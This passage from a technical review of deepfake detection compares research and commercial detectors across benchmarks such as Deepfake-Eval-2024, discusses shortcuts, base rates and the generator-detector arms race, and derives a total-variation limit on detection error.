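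An audit found that the plain network and the combined network had been trained under different settings. When trained with the plain network's settings, two versions with frequency streams averaged 0.9563 and 0.9619 over three runs, compared with 0.9565 for the plain network. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a smaller gain remains possible. The frequency stream carried information, since it scored 0.853 on its own. Either the plain network had already extracted the same information from the pixels, or the combined network did not use it. All the fakes were of the FaceForensics++ generation, so the result doesn't apply to diffusion images.

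### From GANs to diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. As these models spread in 2022, Corvi and colleagues, in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, and Ricker and colleagues, in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, both found that detectors trained on GAN images did much worse on diffusion images than on GAN images. Ricker and colleagues did get good results after training detectors on diffusion images.

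The traces differ because the two kinds of generator build images differently. A GAN produces an image in one pass, enlarging it in stages. Many diffusion models work at the image's final size throughout, predicting at each step what noise to remove. Ricker and colleagues found that the regular grid was mostly missing from the spectra of such images, and that the images had less fine detail than real photos. Corvi and colleagues found that some diffusion models leave visible patterns in the spectrum, but that these vary between models.

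Stable Diffusion is one of the diffusion models that can leave the upsampling traces found in GAN images. It removes noise from a small, compressed version of the image, and a decoder then enlarges the result. When Yan and colleagues averaged the spectra of their fakes, they saw similar checkerboard patterns in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the face-swap program SimSwap and a GAN-based face editor. Upsampling traces can therefore appear in images from both GANs and diffusion models, but not reliably enough for a detector to depend on them.

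### Borrowing a general-purpose network

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha and colleagues argued that a network trained on one generator's fakes learns that generator's trace and treats any image without it as real. They gave up on choosing a cue and used CLIP, a large network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's vision encoder describes an image as a list of numbers. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. They assumed that a general description of an image also reflects whether it is real, and that an encoder never trained to find fakes can't have specialized in one generator.

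DF40 supports using such encoders, although Yan and colleagues trained theirs further on fakes. After training on face swaps made from FaceForensics++ footage, Xception had an AUC of 0.922 on the same kinds of swap made from Celeb-DF footage and 0.892 on reenactments made from FaceForensics++ footage. When both the footage and the type of forgery changed, its AUC fell to 0.657. CLIP scored 0.967, 0.908 and 0.744 in the same tests. With more varied training fakes, the larger version of CLIP averaged 0.898 over 12 test sets and Xception 0.644. Four detectors that added specialized components to Xception did about as well as Xception alone.

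A good encoder doesn't rule out shortcuts. Yan and colleagues trained detectors on reenactments and tested them on fakes made with StyleCLIP, a face-editing program. Xception's AUC was 0.006, which means it ranked real and fake almost exactly backward. The training fakes had been blurrier than the real videos, so the network had learned to treat low resolution as a sign of a fake, but the StyleCLIP fakes were sharper than the real photos they were tested against. CLIP made the same mistake less consistently and scored 0.298.

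Yermakov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would turn an encoder into a good deepfake detector. Their method, GenD, adjusts only the encoder's normalization layers, which rescale and shift the numbers passing through the network. These layers hold about 90,000 of the encoder's roughly 304 million parameters, or 0.03%, and the rest stay fixed. GenD also scales the vector describing each image to length 1, so that all the vectors lie on a sphere. During training, one extra loss term pulls the vectors of same-class images together, and another spreads the vectors over the sphere.

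They trained three encoders this way on FaceForensics++ alone and tested them on 14 other collections of face videos from 2019 to 2025. The mean AUC was 0.912 with CLIP, 0.914 with Meta's Perception Encoder and 0.916 with Meta's DINOv3. Two recent competing methods, also built on CLIP, averaged 0.884 and 0.885. When they left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, an approach close to that of Ojha and colleagues, the means were between 0.707 and 0.760. Tuning the normalization layers accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the two extra training terms added less than one AUC point.

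GenD's lead over its rivals is probably smaller than it appears from these averages. Yermakov and colleagues decided when to stop training by using videos from four of the 14 collections, though not the test videos themselves. On the other ten, GenD's means are between 0.930 and 0.940, and those of its rivals are 0.917 and 0.922. GenD also did much worse on some collections than on others. Its best version reached only 0.794 on DeepSpeak v2, from 2025.

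In *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, Delibaşoğlu (2026) found that unchanged encoders did better on fully generated faces than on edited ones. Three encoders with linear classifiers trained mostly on GAN faces were 89% to 99% accurate on the Midjourney set from DF40, but 32% to 64% accurate on images from two face-editing programs.

The editing and Midjourney results both have other possible explanations. The real photos in the editing tests were only about 90 by 120 pixels, and the classifiers called most of them fake. The real photos in the Midjourney test came from FFHQ, a collection that also supplied 9,000 of the training photos, so a classifier could have done well by recognizing FFHQ photos. One encoder caught every Midjourney face but only 58% of the GAN faces in another set, although its training fakes were mostly GAN faces.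 The study also covered only four of DF40's 40 methods.

Frequency analysis has returned, now combined with encoders. In *Lightweight Generalized DeepFake Face Detection with WAVIE*, Pulkit, Ruhela and colleagues (2026) combined the descriptions from all 24 layers of CLIP and used a wavelet transform to split the result into coarse and fine components. Their detector's per-frame AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.852, against 0.750 for plain CLIP. This result doesn't contradict Aliyev and Rustamov, because the wavelet is applied to CLIP's list of numbers, whose order is unrelated to position in the image. An earlier detector that applied a wavelet only to CLIP's final description scored 0.759, so combining the layers may account for most of the gain.

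### Sixteen methods on 291 generators

Most of these comparisons test detectors that researchers have just trained for the purpose. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, instead ran 16 published methods, in 23 versions, as their developers released them. They drew samples from 12 collections that together hold 2.6 million images from 291 generators, and set the threshold at 0.5 for every detector.

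The best method, Community Forensics, had an average accuracy of 75.0% according to the paper's summary and 78.0% according to its results table. CNNSpot, the detector by Wang and colleagues, had the lowest average, 37.5%. The detector by Frank and colleagues averaged 48.8%, and the one by Ojha and colleagues 40.7%. On average, the methods recognized 87% of images from ProGAN and 73% from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 18–30% from the newer Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7. A few detectors were still almost perfect on some recent generators.

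The figures for single generators are presumably recall, since a generator produces only fakes. Some of the 12 collections may also contain only fakes. One detector was right on just 0.2% of a collection, and if half the images were real, it would have gotten nearly all of those wrong too. If some collections do contain only fakes, the averages are weak evidence about false alarms. The fixed threshold also hurt some detectors, which had an AUC above 0.8 on a collection but an accuracy below 50%. Adjusting the threshold would make them more accurate, but would require labeled examples of the new images.

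No ranking of detectors held across collections. The SAFE detector was right on 99.8% of one collection and 3.2% of another. Its best score was on GenImage, a widely used benchmark of over a million images, where the average detector reached 80.0%. GenImage combines photos from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that later analysis found GenImage results were confounded by differences in compression and image size. ImageNet's photos are JPEG files of many sizes, while a generator typically produces images of one or a few fixed sizes, so a detector can use these differences as shortcuts.

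One of Ren and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. A version of the detector AIDE trained only on ProGAN images correctly classified 98.5% of GenImage, although only one of that benchmark's eight generators is a GAN. It correctly classified 4.7% of MNW, a collection that covers many recent generators.

### Training data or architecture?

Ren and colleagues concluded that training data matters more than a detector's architecture. Their main evidence comes from three versions of the detector AIDE, which share an architecture but were trained on different data. The version trained on GenImage correctly classified 53.5% of the MNW collection, about 49 points more than the version trained on ProGAN. Averaged over all the collections, though, the three versions were only nine points apart, at 57%, 63% and 66%.

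Their results for another family of detectors, DRCT, suggest the opposite. Switching the training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 changed the average accuracy of the CLIP-based version from 72.1% to 71.8%. Keeping the 1.4 images but replacing CLIP with another network, ConvNeXt, lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 51.4%. Comparing successive versions of one generator is a weak test of how much training data matters, but the choice of network clearly mattered here. Even so, part of CLIP's advantage comes from data, because it had already learned from captioned pictures before it was used to detect fakes.

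More controlled experiments mostly point to the importance of training data. Yermakov and colleagues compared training sets in which every fake had its original among the real videos with equally large sets in which none did. Networks trained on the unpaired sets learned those sets faster but did worse on other collections, presumably because they could use differences in people and backgrounds as shortcuts. Training on recent fakes wasn't enough by itself to make a detector work well on other collections. A detector trained on DeepSpeak v2 did poorly on several older collections, while one trained on fakes from the four forgery programs in FaceForensics++ did well on more collections, including some recent ones.

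The format of the training data can matter as much as its content. In Aliyev and Rustamov's experiments, training on frames put through real video compression, rather than JPEG versions of the same frames at the same average quality, raised the AUC on heavily compressed video by 7.48 points. They found no effect nearly as large from the frequency streams. Developers now commonly combine such training with large encoders. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with over 300 participants in which the best entries generally used large pretrained networks, often several together, and trained them on deliberately degraded images.

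Some developers try to keep the training data current instead of finding a lasting cue. Miyachi and Uys of BitMind tested successive versions of the company's detector, which draws on a continuing competition between people who generate fakes and people who detect them. On fakes from generators that the oldest version had never seen, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may have trained on those generators, so the gain could come from wider coverage rather than better detection of fakes from generators new to every version.

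## Tests on circulating fakes, commercial detectors and the arms race, 2024–2026

Researchers made most of the fakes in earlier tests themselves, so they had reliable labels but not the material a newsroom or a platform has to judge. The winners of the 2020 challenge did much worse on clips from the internet, which was an early hint of the difference. From 2024, researchers assembled larger collections of fakes that had circulated and began testing commercial detectors on them too.

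### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Deepfake-Eval-2024 consists of files that people posted on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a deepfake-checking service, during 2024. It holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

To label a file, annotators searched for its original source or a published fact-check. If they found neither, they could label an image fake if it showed at least three typical signs of AI generation, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled text. They marked files they couldn't classify as "unknown", so the most convincing fakes may be missing from the test. For audio, they also consulted commercial detectors, which probably biased the audio samples toward fakes such detectors already catch.

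The collection's makers ran nine open-source detectors on it, three for each medium. They then fine-tuned the detectors (trained them further) on 60% of the files and tested them on the other 40%. The table shows the best result in each group.

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source as released, AUC | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Open-source after fine-tuning, AUC | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
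| Commercial, AUC | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Open-source after fine-tuning, accuracy | 75% | 86% | 69% |
| Commercial, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |

As released, most of the open-source detectors did about as well as guessing. The collection's makers report that AUC fell from the detectors' original tests by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their scores for individual video detectors give a smaller average fall of about 41%, from 0.93 to 0.55, which is still barely above chance.

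Fine-tuning improved most of the detectors, though some of the gain may come from cues specific to this collection. It did not help the CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues, which classified nearly every image as fake before fine-tuning and every image as fake afterward.

The fine-tuned detectors came close to the commercial ones on video and audio, which suggests that the vendors' advantage there lies mainly in their training data. Miyachi and Uys list Hive and Reality Defender among the seven suppliers tested, but contracts kept the scores anonymous, so they can't be matched to named products. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which the collection's makers estimated as a minimum for human analysts. They based that estimate on how often their annotators agreed, though annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

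The released video detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mix real and fake faces, and two of them were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that a diffusion model had probably generated. Fine-tuning narrowed the diffusion gap to 5.4%, but the gap for videos with altered objects or bodies grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that any forgery is in the face, and more training examples don't change that. Among fine-tuned audio detectors, background music lowered accuracy by about 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes. Many other errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

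### Hive and Reality Defender

Hive sells automated content moderation, including a detector for AI-generated media. Reality Defender specializes in deepfake detection. A customer sends a file to either company's servers and gets back a score. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) mention several unnamed vendors that claim more than 98% or 99% accuracy. Four of the tools the researchers tested were right on less than 65% of images.

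The test used the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of political fakes and authentic pictures that people have called fake, mostly from the United States. Ten hired annotators judged each file by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checking sites. The published scores correspond to 200 fake and 32 real images, and 141 fake and 32 real videos, although the methods section gives slightly different counts. Because so few files are real, a program that labels every file fake would be right on 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos.

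In September 2025, Reality Defender was right on 93.5% of the images, the best result of the nine image tools. Lin and colleagues didn't test it on video. Hive was right on 83.6% of the images and 44.5% of the videos. The other two video tools, AI or Not and Incode, were right on 75.1% and 77.3% of the videos. All three video tools did worse on the videos than always answering "fake" would have.

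Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos (65.96%) and wrongly flagged about three of the 32 real ones. Lin and colleagues list the 65.96% as Hive's "false acceptance rate", which in their tables means the share of fakes accepted as real. In one sentence they instead interpret it as a tendency to call real videos fake, but that can't be right, because no whole number out of 32 real videos gives 65.96%.

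A second test, *VendorBench-100*, found similar results for images. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) prioritised difficulty over the number of images. They chose 79 fakes and 21 real photos, including face swaps on genuine selfies, stills from AI video, and real photos in which a phone's AI had edited a small area. Of the 100 images, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The table compares the two products across both tests. Its false-alarm figures for the political test are calculated from the published accuracies.

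| | Reality Defender | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Political images, fakes caught | 94.5% | 81.5% |
| Political images, real ones flagged | 4 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Political videos, fakes caught | not tested | 34.0% |
| Political videos, real ones flagged | not tested | 3 of 32 |
| VendorBench-100, fakes caught | 83.5% | 30.4% |
| VendorBench-100, real ones flagged | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Hive's recall was low because many fakes scored below the 0.5 threshold that the researchers applied, but its scores still distinguished fakes from real files. Its AUC on VendorBench-100 was 0.900, slightly above Reality Defender's 0.890, and its AUC of 0.780 on the political videos was the highest of the three tools. A customer could lower the threshold, but Lin and colleagues point out that users rarely have the labeled files needed to choose a better one.

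Neither test measures false alarms well. A detector that flags none of 21 real photos could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 13%, at the 95% confidence level. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran each detector only once, and they present their collection as a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. Research detectors did poorly on it. GenD, whose mean AUC on collections of face videos was above 0.91, scored 0.597.

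The tests also use different definitions of a fake. Lin and colleagues told their annotators to count memes, cartoons and photos edited with ordinary software as fake. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, a genuine photo with an added caption or sticker counts as real, and a photoshopped one usually counts as unknown. A detector that looks for traces of AI and correctly finds none in a photo edited with ordinary software would be marked wrong in the political test. It's unclear how many of the commercial tools' misses happened for this reason.

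General-purpose chatbots did well on the political files. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.966 on images and 0.853 on video, higher than any of the commercial detectors. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because such models can look up information online. The models may also have learned about some well-known fakes in training. An OpenAI model scored only 0.621 on the mostly obscure images of VendorBench-100, which is more consistent with either explanation than with a general skill at spotting forgeries.

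### When fakes are rare

Nearly half the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are fake. The best commercial video detector caught 77% of the fakes, and 77% of the videos it flagged were fake. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 21%.

Now suppose a platform runs this detector on 10,000 uploaded videos, of which 100 are fake. It correctly flags 77 fakes. It also flags 21% of the 9,900 real videos, or about 2,080. Only 3.6% of the flagged videos are fake, although the detector is exactly as good as before. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

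rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of all files that are fake. Going from the collection to the platform changes only π, from 0.47 to 0.01.

Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on the same collection with a stricter threshold that held the false-positive rate at 1%. The detector caught 58% of the fake images but only 24% of the fake videos. On the imaginary platform, it would catch about 24 fakes and wrongly flag about 99 real videos. Reviewers could probably handle those 123 videos, but the other 76 fakes would get through.

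Developers can also misjudge the false-positive rate before release. In *PairCLIP-SWA*, Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-based detector and, as is usual, kept the saved version that did best on validation images, where it was 98.43% accurate. On a separate set of 10,905 images, that version was 88.85% accurate and labelled 21.1% of the genuine photographs as fake. A version made by averaging the network's weights over the course of training was 94.76% accurate on the same set, though it had ranked last on the validation images.

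### The arms race

Detector developers usually have to react to new generators. When a company releases one, people start posting its output, and existing detectors miss much of it because the traces are unfamiliar. The developers have to notice the problem, collect the new fakes, match them with comparable real files, retrain the detector, check for new false alarms and release an update. Many new fakes circulate undetected in the meantime, and there may be another generator by the time the update is out.

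Without updates, a detector misses more fakes as new generators appear. Lin and colleagues' tests included three detectors from a DARPA program that has since ended, all built for images from GANs or similar networks. These detectors missed between 81.5% and 99.4% of the fake political images.

Even familiar fakes become harder to detect after platforms shrink and recompress them. Miyachi and Uys measured this on face swaps from a benchmark by Sumsub, an identity-verification company. BitMind's AUC was 0.936 on the original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking to 128 pixels. The self-blending detector's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.361 at that size. A detector can also separate real and fake images well by score but still misclassify some at a fixed threshold. On images collected from Facebook, BitMind's AUC was 0.999, but at its fixed threshold it averaged only 90.9%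 accuracy over the real and fake classes. People can also deliberately alter fakes to evade detectors.

Two competitions at the 2026 NTIRE workshop, part of a major computer-vision conference, focused on degraded files. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, the organizers supplied only 1,000 training images, with fakes from a single face-swap program, and let teams add public data. The final test included fakes from other generators and kinds of damage missing from the training images, such as scattered black and white pixels or a faint, enlarged copy of the picture laid over the original. Teams had 24 hours and one attempt. The organizers then ran the leading programs on another 1,000 images that no contestant had seen.

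The winning team, ShallowReal, had an AUC of 0.922 on the first test and 0.917 on the second. It adapted DINOv3, one of the encoders used in GenD, and trained it on images resized at random. Another team did slightly better on the first test, with 0.923, but fell to 0.869 on the second. ShallowReal's steady result is encouraging, but the competition covered only face swaps and reenactments made from one collection of celebrity videos. The organizers ranked entries by AUC partly to avoid problems with thresholds on unfamiliar images, but anyone who uses a detector to make decisions still has them.

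*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Ali, Boulila and colleagues, 2026) describes the other competition, which covered AI-generated images in general. It used 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators, with 36 kinds of alteration such as cropping and blurring. There were 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. This competition used AUC as well.

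Robustness to compression doesn't help much against a generator that leaves new traces, so Miyachi and Uys argue for updating detectors continually. BitMind builds its product from the winning detectors in a competition. Some participants earn rewards for fakes that fool the current detectors, and others for detectors that catch the fakes. New material enters the pool about every four hours.

The version BitMind finished on April 15, 2026 caught 92.3% of the fake images and 80.0% of the fake videos that participants made in late June and early July. This is better evidence than a test on old generators, because none of those files existed when training ended. But the stream contains no real files, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and three weeks is too short to show how fast the detector goes out of date. The researchers describe the training data as days behind new generators,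 but the product lags by more, since the April version was still in service when they published their results, in July or later.

BitMind's April version had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024, about level with the best scores from anonymous commercial detectors. By then the fakes were roughly two years old, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect newly circulating ones.

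### A limit on any detector

Better training can't help once real and fake files are too much alike. Let P(A) be the share of real files that fall in some set A, and Q(A) the share of fakes that do. A detector that flags exactly the files in A makes two kinds of error: it flags a share P(A) of the real files and misses a share 1 − Q(A) of the fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake files, its overall error is

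½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½(1 − [Q(A) − P(A)])

The best possible detector chooses A to make Q(A) − P(A) as large as it can be. Mathematicians call that largest difference the total variation distance, or TV, between the two distributions, so

minimum error = ½(1 − TV)

Suppose a detector can observe only sharpness. Of the real files, 50% are sharp, 30% average and 20% blurry. Of the fakes, 20% are sharp, 30% average and 50% blurry. The detector does best by flagging the blurry files, which means it flags 20% of the real files and misses 50% of the fakes, for an average error of 35%. The total variation distance between the real and fake files is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and ½(1 − 0.3) gives the same 35%. If a generator matched real files perfectly, the distance would be 0 and no detector could do better than guessing. Compression can reduce the distance, but can't increase it when a platform processes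 real and fake files in the same way.

Present generators are usually thought to be far from the point where detection fails, though they learn by imitating real data and might be expected to approach it. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind on 21 image generators and got an AUC of at least 0.999 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on real and fake images) of at least 99% on 18 of them. Any detector's accuracy sets a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and fake images, which has a maximum of 1. An error of 1% means that the distance is at least 0.98.

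The clear exception was Hourglass, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. On Hourglass images, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.856 and a balanced accuracy of only 68.1%, which means the distance is at least 0.36. The true distance could be much larger, since another detector might find traces that this one misses. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector partly relies on traces left by the decoder that many other diffusion models use to enlarge their images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also detected images from GANs, which have no such decoder.

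These floors are less reassuring than they look, because the distance includes every difference between the two sets of files, including shortcuts. Results on circulating files are better evidence that usable traces remain. Fine-tuning raised one detector's AUC on the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024 from 0.58 to 0.92, so the theoretical limit can't explain the lower score.
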